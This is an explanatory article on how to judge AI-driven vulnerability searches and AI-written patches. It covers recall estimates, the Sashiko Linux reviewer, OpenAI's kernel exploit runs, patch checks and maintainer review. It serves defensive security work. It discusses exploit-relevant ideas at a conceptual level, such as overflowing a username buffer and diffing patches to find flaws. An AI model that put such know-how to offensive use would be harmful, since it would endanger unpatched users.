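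In 49 such cases, the researchers gave three models access to the whole code repository. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most flaws, 69% (95% interval 56% to 81%). They also showed the models 40 pull requests (proposed code changes) that had introduced a flaw. GPT-5.5 did best on those, at 57% (interval 42% to 72%). That score may be a little high, because it came after a round of automatic tuning of the instructions, and the researchers saw signs that such tuning can fit the test cases too closely.

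The main risk of testing a model on old flaws is that public advisories and fixes end up in its training data, so it may identify a famous bug without being able to find a similar one. Airbnb reduces this risk by using its internal records. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) instead used 50 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, which works until newer models are trained on them.

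Testers can also look for signs of memorisation. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if a flaw in a library affects the programs that use it, prompted models to complete text from the public code changes its cases are based on. None of the 38 completions was a near-exact match, and only one contained an exact run of ten tokens. This is reassuring, but a model that can't reproduce a fix may still have learned from it.

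Even with private records, the list includes only flaws that somebody found. If people and models tend to overlook the same flaws, measured recall will be too high. Shi and colleagues point to a different bias. If a test gives credit only for the listed flaw, a model that finds another real flaw gets no credit for it.

### Planting flaws

A team can also plant flaws in a private copy of its program and count how many the model finds. If the model finds 14 of 20, its recall is 70%, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If the model found 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

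If the same scan also found 30 real flaws, 70% recall would mean the program had about 43 in all, with 13 still hidden. Across the whole interval for recall, about 5 to 32 could still be hidden.

A clean result makes a flaw less likely but doesn't rule one out, and the team can use the same figures to estimate the remaining risk. Suppose similar modules have a 30% chance of containing one serious flaw, and a model with 70% recall finds nothing in this one. The chance that the module is flawed falls to (0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7), or about 11%. Across the interval for recall, it would be between 6% and 18%.

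All of this assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones. A team can easily delete a length check, and a model can easily notice that it is missing. Inventing a flaw like the OpenBSD bug, which depended on several conditions at once, is much harder. The system in *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) found 36 of the 40 flaws in a benchmark, or 90%, but only 9 of the 12 hard ones. It missed only one of the other 28, so a team that tested it on those alone would have measured a recall of 96%.

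### Comparing two searches

The third method estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches, so it needs no list of known flaws. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 20 are the same. The second search found half of the first one's flaws, so its recall is about 50%. Its 30 flaws should then be about half of the total, which suggests 60 in all (40 × 30 ÷ 20). The two searches found 50 different flaws between them, so about 10 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both.

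The calculation works only if a flaw that one search finds is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. This is probably not true of two language models trained on much the same code, because a flaw that is easy for one to find tends to be easy for the other. That increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

In an extreme case, the program might really have 100 flaws, 40 of which depend on interactions between files that neither model follows. Both searches can find only the other 60. They could still produce the same counts of 40, 30 and 20, and the defender would again conclude that 10 flaws remained, when the true number was 50. If the two searches specialised in different kinds of flaw, they would overlap too little and the estimate would be too high.

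*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this method for fuzzing because the results aren't independent and it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. If the team mistakes a shared flaw for two different ones, it will overestimate the total.

OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel allows a rough calculation of this kind. According to IBTimes Australia, 588 of the 948 flaws that OpenAI exploited were previously unknown, so other people had already found the remaining 360, or 38%. If their searches were independent of OpenAI's, they had found about 38% of all the kernel's flaws of this type. Many of them probably used similar models on the same parts of the kernel, so the true share is likely lower.

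For fuzzing, *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the chance that the next test input will reach something new. If that chance is one in a million, more testing with the same fuzzer is probably a waste of money. But the estimate applies only to inputs from that fuzzer, and an attacker may construct an input that it would almost never produce.

### The Sashiko tests

Sashiko is an open-source AI reviewer that checks proposed changes to the Linux kernel. It belongs to the Linux Foundation, and Google pays for the computing. Kernel developers often add a "Fixes:" tag to a bug fix, naming the earlier change that caused the bug. Sashiko's developers took the last 1,000 fixes with such tags, without filtering them, and tested whether Sashiko could find the original bugs. According to Sashiko's own description, it found 53.6% of them using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

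A sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of only about three percentage points. But the sample includes ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, so recall for security flaws alone could differ. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

The sample includes only bugs that human reviewers missed, so humans were bound to score zero. Sashiko's documentation suggests from this result that the tool is in some sense already above human level, but the test can't show that, because Sashiko might miss many of the bugs that humans catch. The test does support adding Sashiko to human review, since it could have caught about half of the known bugs that got past people.

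The test doesn't measure false alarms. Every change in it had a known bug, so a reviewer that objected to everything would have scored 100%. In *False positive identification rate*, a reader discussion on the Linux news site LWN, Paf (2026) defended the test as a check against bugs important enough for someone to fix. Another reader replied that a convincing false alarm could lead a developer to add a new bug. Paf thought this worry was overblown because, in Paf's experience, Sashiko was rarely wrong when it firmly called something a bug.

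Kernel maintainers disagree about how many false alarms Sashiko raises, according to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026). Andrew Morton, who wants to make Sashiko mandatory for memory-management code, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was the rate per review, and that a review can contain several comments. bexelbie counted 466 findings in 204 reviews, or about 2.3 per review. If 60% of those reviews contained exactly one real bug and the rest contained none, only about 26% of the findings would be correct. The actual share is unknown because bexelbie sorted the findings by subject but didn't check whether they were correct.

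### Recall on whole codebases in 2026

Published figures for how well AI models find security flaws vary widely. OpenAI claimed 92% accuracy for its Aardvark agent on known and artificial flaws in test repositories, according to SC Media's *New OpenAI Aardvark agent automates vulnerability management* (2025). OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Cyber had a recall of 40.3% on a benchmark for testing websites, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

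| System | Flaws it had to find | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2 | 40 benchmark flaws | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 past flaws, searching Airbnb's repository | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 past flaws, reviewing Airbnb's pull requests | 57% |
| Sashiko with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bugs behind 1,000 Linux repairs | 53.6% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI's website-testing benchmark | 40.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same website-testing benchmark | 32% |

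Apart from the two OpenAI models at the bottom, each system in the table had a different task, so the table doesn't rank them. It shows that a vendor's recall figure may not hold for a defender's own code. *VulnGym* (2026), which contains 408 vulnerability entries from 184 public advisories, found that the harder flaws remained largely unsolved and that results varied with the combination of model and agent software.

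Repeated searches also give different results. *Antaeus* (2026) compared its own system, which analyses every function under consideration, with agents that choose where to look. Over three runs, the agents found a given confirmed vulnerability less than 60% of the time on average, while Antaeus found it more than 85% of the time. Agents that choose where to look can miss a flaw because they never read the function that contains it.

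Shi and colleagues gave five models 12 hours on each of 11 programs that fuzzers had already tested for 72 hours. Together, the models found 13 confirmed bugs. The best model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, found seven. Qwen3.7-Max found none, so a defender who had used only that model would have received 11 reports of no flaws. GLM-5.2 found two bugs in the database program SQLite that the other four models missed.

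None of the five found a bug in PHP. But the problem behind October's serious PHP flaws had been in the language for at least two years, so the tested version very probably contained it. The test may not have run the affected part of PHP, in which case the clean result does not apply to that part.

### How the model and the effort affect a clean result

A single run that finds no flaws may be weak evidence that there are none. In a 2025 experiment, Sean Heelan asked three models to look for a flaw in the Linux kernel that he already knew about. According to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, OpenAI's o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it in all 100. At o3's rate, a defender would need about 36 independent runs for a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once.

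OpenAI has made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. In July 2026, its GPT-5.6 Sol model exploited 166 Linux kernel flaws. In October, a newer cyber model exploited 948 using the same testing system, ETV Bharat reported, even though developers had spent the three months in between hardening the kernel, according to Infobae.

If the October flaws were already in the kernel in July, GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited at most 18% of the flaws the two runs revealed. New code may have introduced some of the October flaws after July, but probably not most of them. An owner who took the July run as proof that the rest of the kernel had no flaws would have been badly wrong.

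OpenAI also spent more on the second run. Enter.co's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux* puts the July cost at $513,690, compared with about $1.2 million in October. The later run produced 5.7 times as many exploited flaws for 2.4 times the money, so the cost per flaw fell from about $3,100 to $1,280. The extra spending alone probably doesn't explain the increase in exploited flaws.

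The comparison has other limits. It counts only flaws that the models exploited, so it may leave out some that GPT-5.6 Sol noticed but couldn't exploit. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) points out that the figures come from OpenAI's own tests. The October run examined only about 7% of the kernel's code, so it is no evidence that the rest is sound.

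Mozilla had a similar experience with Firefox. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, told Help Net Security that GPT-6 Cyber found previously unknown high-severity flaws in the browser after the company had already hardened it with several generations of frontier models. Each new model found flaws that the earlier ones had missed.

### Defenders with a weaker model

In August, OpenAI recommended Daybreak Blue, which includes GPT-5.6 Sol, as the starting point for most defenders. If a small company scans its code with that model and finds nothing, the result is weaker evidence that the code has no flaws than the same result from GPT-6 Cyber. By November, Blue users could also use the newer GPT-6 Astra with its standard safeguards, so the gap between what they and GPT-6 Cyber users can find may be smaller than the Linux figures suggest.

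Outside testing also found a large difference between model generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra succeeded on 63% and 39%. Some challenges allowed the use of known flaws, so these rates don't measure recall. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, Elite, so even Astra's failure to break into a system is weak evidence that nobody can.

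A clean result from a weaker model is still useful against attackers with similar tools and budgets, but it becomes less useful as they get better models, even if the company never changes its code. The company can pay for repeated searches of the code that outsiders can reach, and use a second model from another developer. It could also hire a testing firm with a higher tier of access to check the most exposed parts. If a model's filters block a request, the company should list that code as unexamined, because a refusal can otherwise be mistaken for a clean result.

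### What a proof adds

In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what the code must do and use software to check a mathematical proof that the code meets it. For the username server, the specification might be that the copying routine never writes past the 16th byte. Sending 200 As tests one input, while a proof covers every possible name. If a programmer later deletes the length check, the software will reject the proof.

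A proof that software meets its specification covers only the property specified. A server with no memory-safety flaws can still send one customer another customer's invoice. The specification may also be wrong. If it allows any logged-in customer to fetch any invoice, a server can leak invoices and still be proved to meet it.

A proof about source code also usually assumes that the compiler translates it correctly and that the processor, operating system and libraries behave as expected. The proof doesn't stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* argues that verification, like fuzzing, gives little or no empirical evidence about the vulnerabilities that remain. That seems to understate the evidence about the property the engineers proved, but it is right about the rest of the program. Because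 specifications and proofs take a lot of work, they make the most sense for small, critical parts such as encryption or the code that reads messages from strangers.

### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge a report of no flaws only if the auditors describe how they searched. This table uses invented figures to show what they might record for the username server.

| Item | Example |
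|---|---|
| Code covered | Login and invoice code, 12,000 of 60,000 lines; payment code and outside libraries not examined |
| Versions | Exact version of the source code and its settings; model, agent software and access tier; dates of the search |
| Flaws sought | Memory errors and missing permission checks |
| Attempts | Ten runs on each file, with a test for every suspected flaw; three requests blocked, with the files affected |
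| Cost | $900 for the model and two days of an engineer's time |
| Measured recall | 14 of 20 planted flaws (70%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 85%) |

The auditors should measure recall with the same model, instructions and number of runs that they used for the audit. If they ran the model 50 times on the planted flaws and once on the real code, a recall of 70% would apply to a much more thorough search than the one the customer paid for.

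They should also break recall down by type of flaw. The 14 planted flaws the model found might include all ten memory errors but only four of the ten missing permission checks. The clean result would then be fairly good evidence about the username bug, although ten out of ten is still consistent with a true recall of about 72%. It would be poor evidence that Ana can't read Ben's invoice, because the model missed most of the planted flaws of that kind.

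## Whether the patch is right

Suppose an audit of the username server finds the missing length check, and the model proposes a patch that makes the login page reject any name longer than 16 letters. When the tester sends the 200 As again, the server returns an error message instead of crashing.

But the server also has a page where customers can change their username, and that page passes the new name to the same copying routine. An attacker can log in with a short name, change it to 200 As and overwrite the memory as before. The patch stopped the demonstrated attack but didn't fix the copying routine. A check inside that routine would protect both pages and any later page that uses it.

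### Five checks and what gets past them

A reviewer can run five checks on a patch, roughly in order of increasing effort, but a bad patch can pass any one of them.

| Check | A bad patch that could still pass |
|---|---|
| The proof of concept no longer works | One that checks names only on the login page |
| The program's existing tests pass | The same patch, if nobody ever wrote a test for long names |
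| New tests try variants of the attack | One that counts letters instead of bytes, if no test uses accented letters |
| The program otherwise behaves as before | One that cuts long names to 16 letters, if the tests never compare two similar names |
| Someone who knows the code agrees | One with a mistake that the reviewer also overlooks |

A patch can pass the first check without fixing the flaw. An exploit often depends on exactly where the program keeps things in memory, so an unrelated change can break the exploit. Running the proof of concept under a memory-error detector guards against this.

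Patches for flaws that depend on timing are harder to check. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (Bai and Zhang, 2026) describes a flaw in Linux's networking code that let the kernel use memory it had already freed. An AI-written patch changed the order of the shutdown steps, which shortened the period when this could happen but didn't eliminate it. The developers' own fix changed how the kernel protects the shared data. A ten-minute test, like the one used in the paper, could easily miss a crash that has become rare.

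For the third check, the tester should try names of 15, 16 and 17 letters on every page that accepts one. She should also try accented letters, which usually take two bytes each, so 16 of them need 32 bytes. The model can write these tests, but if its patch doesn't account for accented letters, its tests may leave them out too. Someone who hasn't seen the patch should write at least some of the tests.

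The tester can check the program's other behaviour by sending a day's ordinary requests to the old and new versions and comparing the answers. This would catch a patch that locks out customers with 12-letter names, but it might miss one that shortens long names. Shortening could give two customers the same account if their names start with the same 16 letters, which would replace one vulnerability with another. One of curl's November reports likewise proposed a change that would have created a vulnerability.

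A person who knows the server would remember the page for changing usernames. But people miss things too, and human reviewers had missed all 1,000 of the Linux bugs in Sashiko's test.

### How often the patches are right

Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel tried generating patches with AI in early 2026. He told The Register that a "really stupid prompt" had turned up 60 problems, each with a fix (*Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore*, 2026). About two-thirds of the patches were right. The rest were wrong but still pointed to a relatively real problem. Even the correct patches needed cleaning up, better descriptions and work to fit them into the kernel.

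This was one person's rough count of one batch, though Kroah-Hartman is unusually well qualified to judge kernel patches. If exactly 40 of the 60 patches were right, the true rate could plausibly be between 54% and 77%. Newer models may do better.

A bad patch for a real flaw can do more harm than a false alarm, because the maintainer may close the report believing the flaw is fixed. If automatic checks passed 38 of the 40 good patches and six of the 20 bad ones, a reviewer would receive 44 patches, about one in seven of them wrong, and couldn't tell from the test results which ones they were.

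Bai and Zhang's main study shows what experts object to when they send a patch back for revision. Kernel developers send patches to a mailing list, where reviewers comment and the author posts a new version. The researchers collected 6,946 bugs that developers had fixed after a report from syzbot, Google's automatic testing system for the kernel. For 1,099 of these bugs, they found more than one version of the patch, and they sorted the discussion of 1,600 revisions by subject.

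| Subject of the discussion | Share of revisions |
|---|---|
| Whether the patch was correct | 42.1% |
| How the author described the change | 40.2% |
| How the patch used or changed internal interfaces | 36.7% |
| Timing problems between parts of the kernel | 28.9% |
| Whether the fix was complete | 26.6% |

The shares are approximate because the researchers sorted comments by keyword and a revision could involve several subjects. The shares also exclude patches that reviewers accepted at the first attempt. Still, in more than a quarter of the revisions, the discussion was about whether the patch fixed the whole problem. An incomplete fix was also the mistake in the username example. Many of the other objections were unrelated to security, so reviewers may send back a patch even if it fixes the flaw.

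The location of a kernel crash also does not reliably show where the code needs repair. Only 3.1% of the fixes that the researchers could locate changed the function that had crashed, though 77.5% were in the same file. In one case, a warning appeared in a tool that records which code a test has run, but the fix was to add a missing line of cleanup to the code for short-range radio.

A short patch can still be hard to get right. Fixing one bug in the code for an Apple file system took five versions of the patch and 1,166 days of discussion. The first version changed 76 lines, while the one that developers accepted added two.

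Bai and Zhang also tested AI repair on six recent kernel bugs. Claude, working as a coding agent, started from the crash report and a first candidate patch. Its code compiled for five of the six bugs but fixed only one. When the researchers gave it similar past bugs and the lessons from their reviews, it fixed four. With further advice from a small model trained on old patch discussions, it fixed five.

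Six bugs are too few to establish a success rate, and the researchers chose only bugs whose patches had needed revision. But the same agent did much better once it had reviewers' earlier objections. A maintainer who writes down such objections may get better patches as well as better reports.

### From a contest to the Linux kernel

The earlier benchmark for automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended in August 2025. The teams' systems had to work without human help to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. The scoring rewarded patches that stopped the attack and kept the software working. No maintainer had to accept the patches, because the flaws didn't exist in the real projects.

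OpenAI's October run on the Linux kernel went further by producing patches for 948 real cases. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told the model to run static checks on each patch, follow the practices in nearby code and search for variants of the flaw to make sure the patch was complete.

OpenAI's count of 948 depends on the patches, because OpenAI grouped the exploits by the patch that would fix them. A flaw would be counted twice if two patches each blocked a different route to it, such as separate checks on the login page and the username page. A patch that changed too much could cause two flaws to be counted as one.

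By early November, OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws, according to Help Net Security. The kernel's developers had fixed 61 flaws by the end of the run and were preparing to fix another 43, apparently without using OpenAI's patches. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) credits the hundred or so fixes to other contributors, and TechRadar says the maintainers had already patched the 61 when OpenAI finished its analysis.

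The 61 flaws therefore don't show how often maintainers accept OpenAI's patches. They could still be a useful test of those patches, because each flaw now has one fix that the maintainers chose and another that the model wrote. OpenAI could publish how often its own patch would have removed the same cause as the maintainers' fix.

The clearest later sign of progress comes from Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator. On 8 November he wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", ITPro reported. He was describing the whole kernel, which has far more developers than most projects. Anthropic's public ledger covers many smaller projects, and by Poireault's figures, the 217 fixed flaws were only about 4% of its distinct findings. A missing fix doesn't show that anyone rejected a patch, since the maintainer may not have read the report yet.

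### From an accepted fix to an installed one

After maintainers accept a patch, it still has to reach a release, then the distributions that package the software, and finally each machine, and it can get stuck at any of these steps. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses projects that have fixed a flaw in the code they are developing but not in a version they have released. Users of that version may install every update and still be vulnerable.

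A researcher at Anthropic reported a Linux flaw that shows the delay at the next step. When someone opened a network connection in a certain way, the kernel could free memory while another processor core was still reading it. The four-line fix makes the kernel wait until every reader has finished. Claude had written an attack that gained full control of some servers over the network, without a login.

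Kernel developers put the fix into their stable versions in mid-October. Hackaday notes that Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October. Their users had no official update, but they could turn off the networking feature the attack used and restart the affected programs. One researcher found about 2.1 million servers reachable through that feature and saw scans that appeared to be looking for the flaw. Hackaday had not yet seen large-scale attacks.

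The last step, installing the patch, depends heavily on who does it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* followed 87,865 websites after PHP released its fix on 21 October.

| Who updates PHP | Sites with the fix after two days | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The owner of each cloud server | 12.5% | 22.7% |

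IPinfo left out sites that already showed the fix on 22 October, so the figures exclude the owners who updated fastest. It also relied on the version number each site reported, which doesn't always change when a Linux distribution installs a fix. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap. Most of the cloud sites that didn't update were running old versions before the flaw became known.

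The earlier example with 1,000 systems assumed that owners update half of the remaining unpatched systems every three months, which would mean about 10% are updated after two weeks. The cloud owners updated a larger share than that, but this flaw was widely reported, and more than half of their updates came in the first two days. The steady pace in the example may overestimate how quickly owners update if they don't do it at once.

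Administrators also have more to install. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Microsoft's November release fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025. American federal agencies had three days to patch a flaw in the remote-login program OpenSSH that attackers were already using. Rushed patching can also cause problems. According to IPinfo, the US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from coming back up during a days-long outage at the National Security Agency.

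An administrator who can't install every patch can start with those for flaws that attackers are known to use. The American government keeps a list of such flaws, which by mid-November included only about 200 of the year's roughly 95,000 catalogued vulnerabilities. The list is a good way to set priorities, but it includes a flaw only after attackers have used it against somebody.

### What a patch tells an attacker

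Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the program before and after an update, as anyone could with the OpenBSD fix. If the username patch adds a length check only to the login page, an attacker who reads it carefully may notice that the other page has none. An incomplete patch can therefore endanger even people who install it promptly.

This comparison used to require expertise that few people had. LinuxSecurity explains that someone had to read a cryptic change to the kernel, trace its effects through complicated code and build a working attack, and the time this took often let administrators test and install the update. Models can now do much of that work. *The Mythos We Have At Home* (Holmwood, 2026) describes one researcher's attempt to build such a system from off-the-shelf parts.

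Anthropic's Firefox experiment measured the same danger. Anthropic notes that Mozilla had patched all of the flaws in Firefox 148, so the exploits that Mythos Preview wrote would have threatened only people who hadn't updated. OpenAI expects that less capable models may also be able to write exploits once a flaw is public, so restricting the best models does less to protect people who update late than to protect software with undiscovered flaws.

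Keeping a finished patch secret isn't a good idea, because someone else may find the flaw before the fix is released. OpenSSH's developers have seen this happen several times with flaws that AI tools had found, and have decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Frequent releases give attackers less time to find a flaw independently, but administrators have more updates to install. It makes most sense to publish a fix when the released versions and the distributions are ready to ship it, and a short embargo gives them time to prepare.

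### Who should approve an AI-written patch

The maintainer is the natural choice to approve a patch, because she knows the code and will have to look after the change for years. But there are too few maintainers. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,633 patches from 2024 to Linux's memory management code. Of these, 53.2% received no review, and maintainers responded to only 23.2%. One maintainer wrote 13.7% of the responses.

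A patch that got no review may never have entered the kernel, because developers abandon many proposals. Still, the figures show that reviewers have little attention to spare, even in a large project with many paid developers. Automatic tools helped only a little. People wrote 92.7% of the replies in a sample from 2015 to 2025, and they most often discussed the design of a change.

The person approving a patch doesn't need access to the model that wrote it. She can read the change, run the proof of concept on the old and new versions, and ask why the author put the check where it is. But she may not be able to attack the patch as well as the model could. Under the tiers of late 2026, the first level of approved access covers checking a patch, but writing new exploits to test it generally requires a higher level that an individual volunteer can't apply for.

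Whoever sends the patch should therefore supply what the maintainer can't produce, including the proof of concept, a clean environment to run it in, tests for variants and a list of every place that uses the faulty code. For a serious flaw, a second team with access to a restricted model could try to defeat the patch and send her the results. Trail of Bits already writes patches in Patch the Planet according to each project's preferences. But the engineers who wrote a patch shouldn't be the only ones trying to defeat it, and neither should another copy of the same model.

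AI reviewers can do some of the routine work. Kroah-Hartman said Sashiko often responds to a patch before a maintainer has time to read it, so the author can fix obvious mistakes first. He also said it doesn't catch everything and some of its comments are wrong. A failed automatic check is a good reason to send a patch back, but maintainers need more than a pass to accept one.

Some projects have one maintainer who is too busy to answer, or none at all. A company that depends on the software can then apply the patch to its own copy, but it has to repeat the work with every new version, and other users stay exposed. Górny (2026), who packages software for the Linux distribution Gentoo, warns in *The next circle of security hell* that when some maintainers stop being reliable, people further down the supply chain take on more of the burden. They too have to judge whether a proposed fix is valid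 and whether it breaks something else.

Paying a new reviewer wouldn't solve the problem immediately, because maintainers first have to trust that person. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, thinks the tricky step is working with a project to get a tested fix accepted (quoted in Higgins, *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*). A company that wants its patches accepted in an emergency should start by helping with ordinary ones.

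If an attack is already under way, the server's owner may not be able to wait for that trust to develop. She can put a filter in front of the username server to reject long names on every page, and remove the filter if it causes trouble. This gives the maintainer time to find out what else calls the copying routine.
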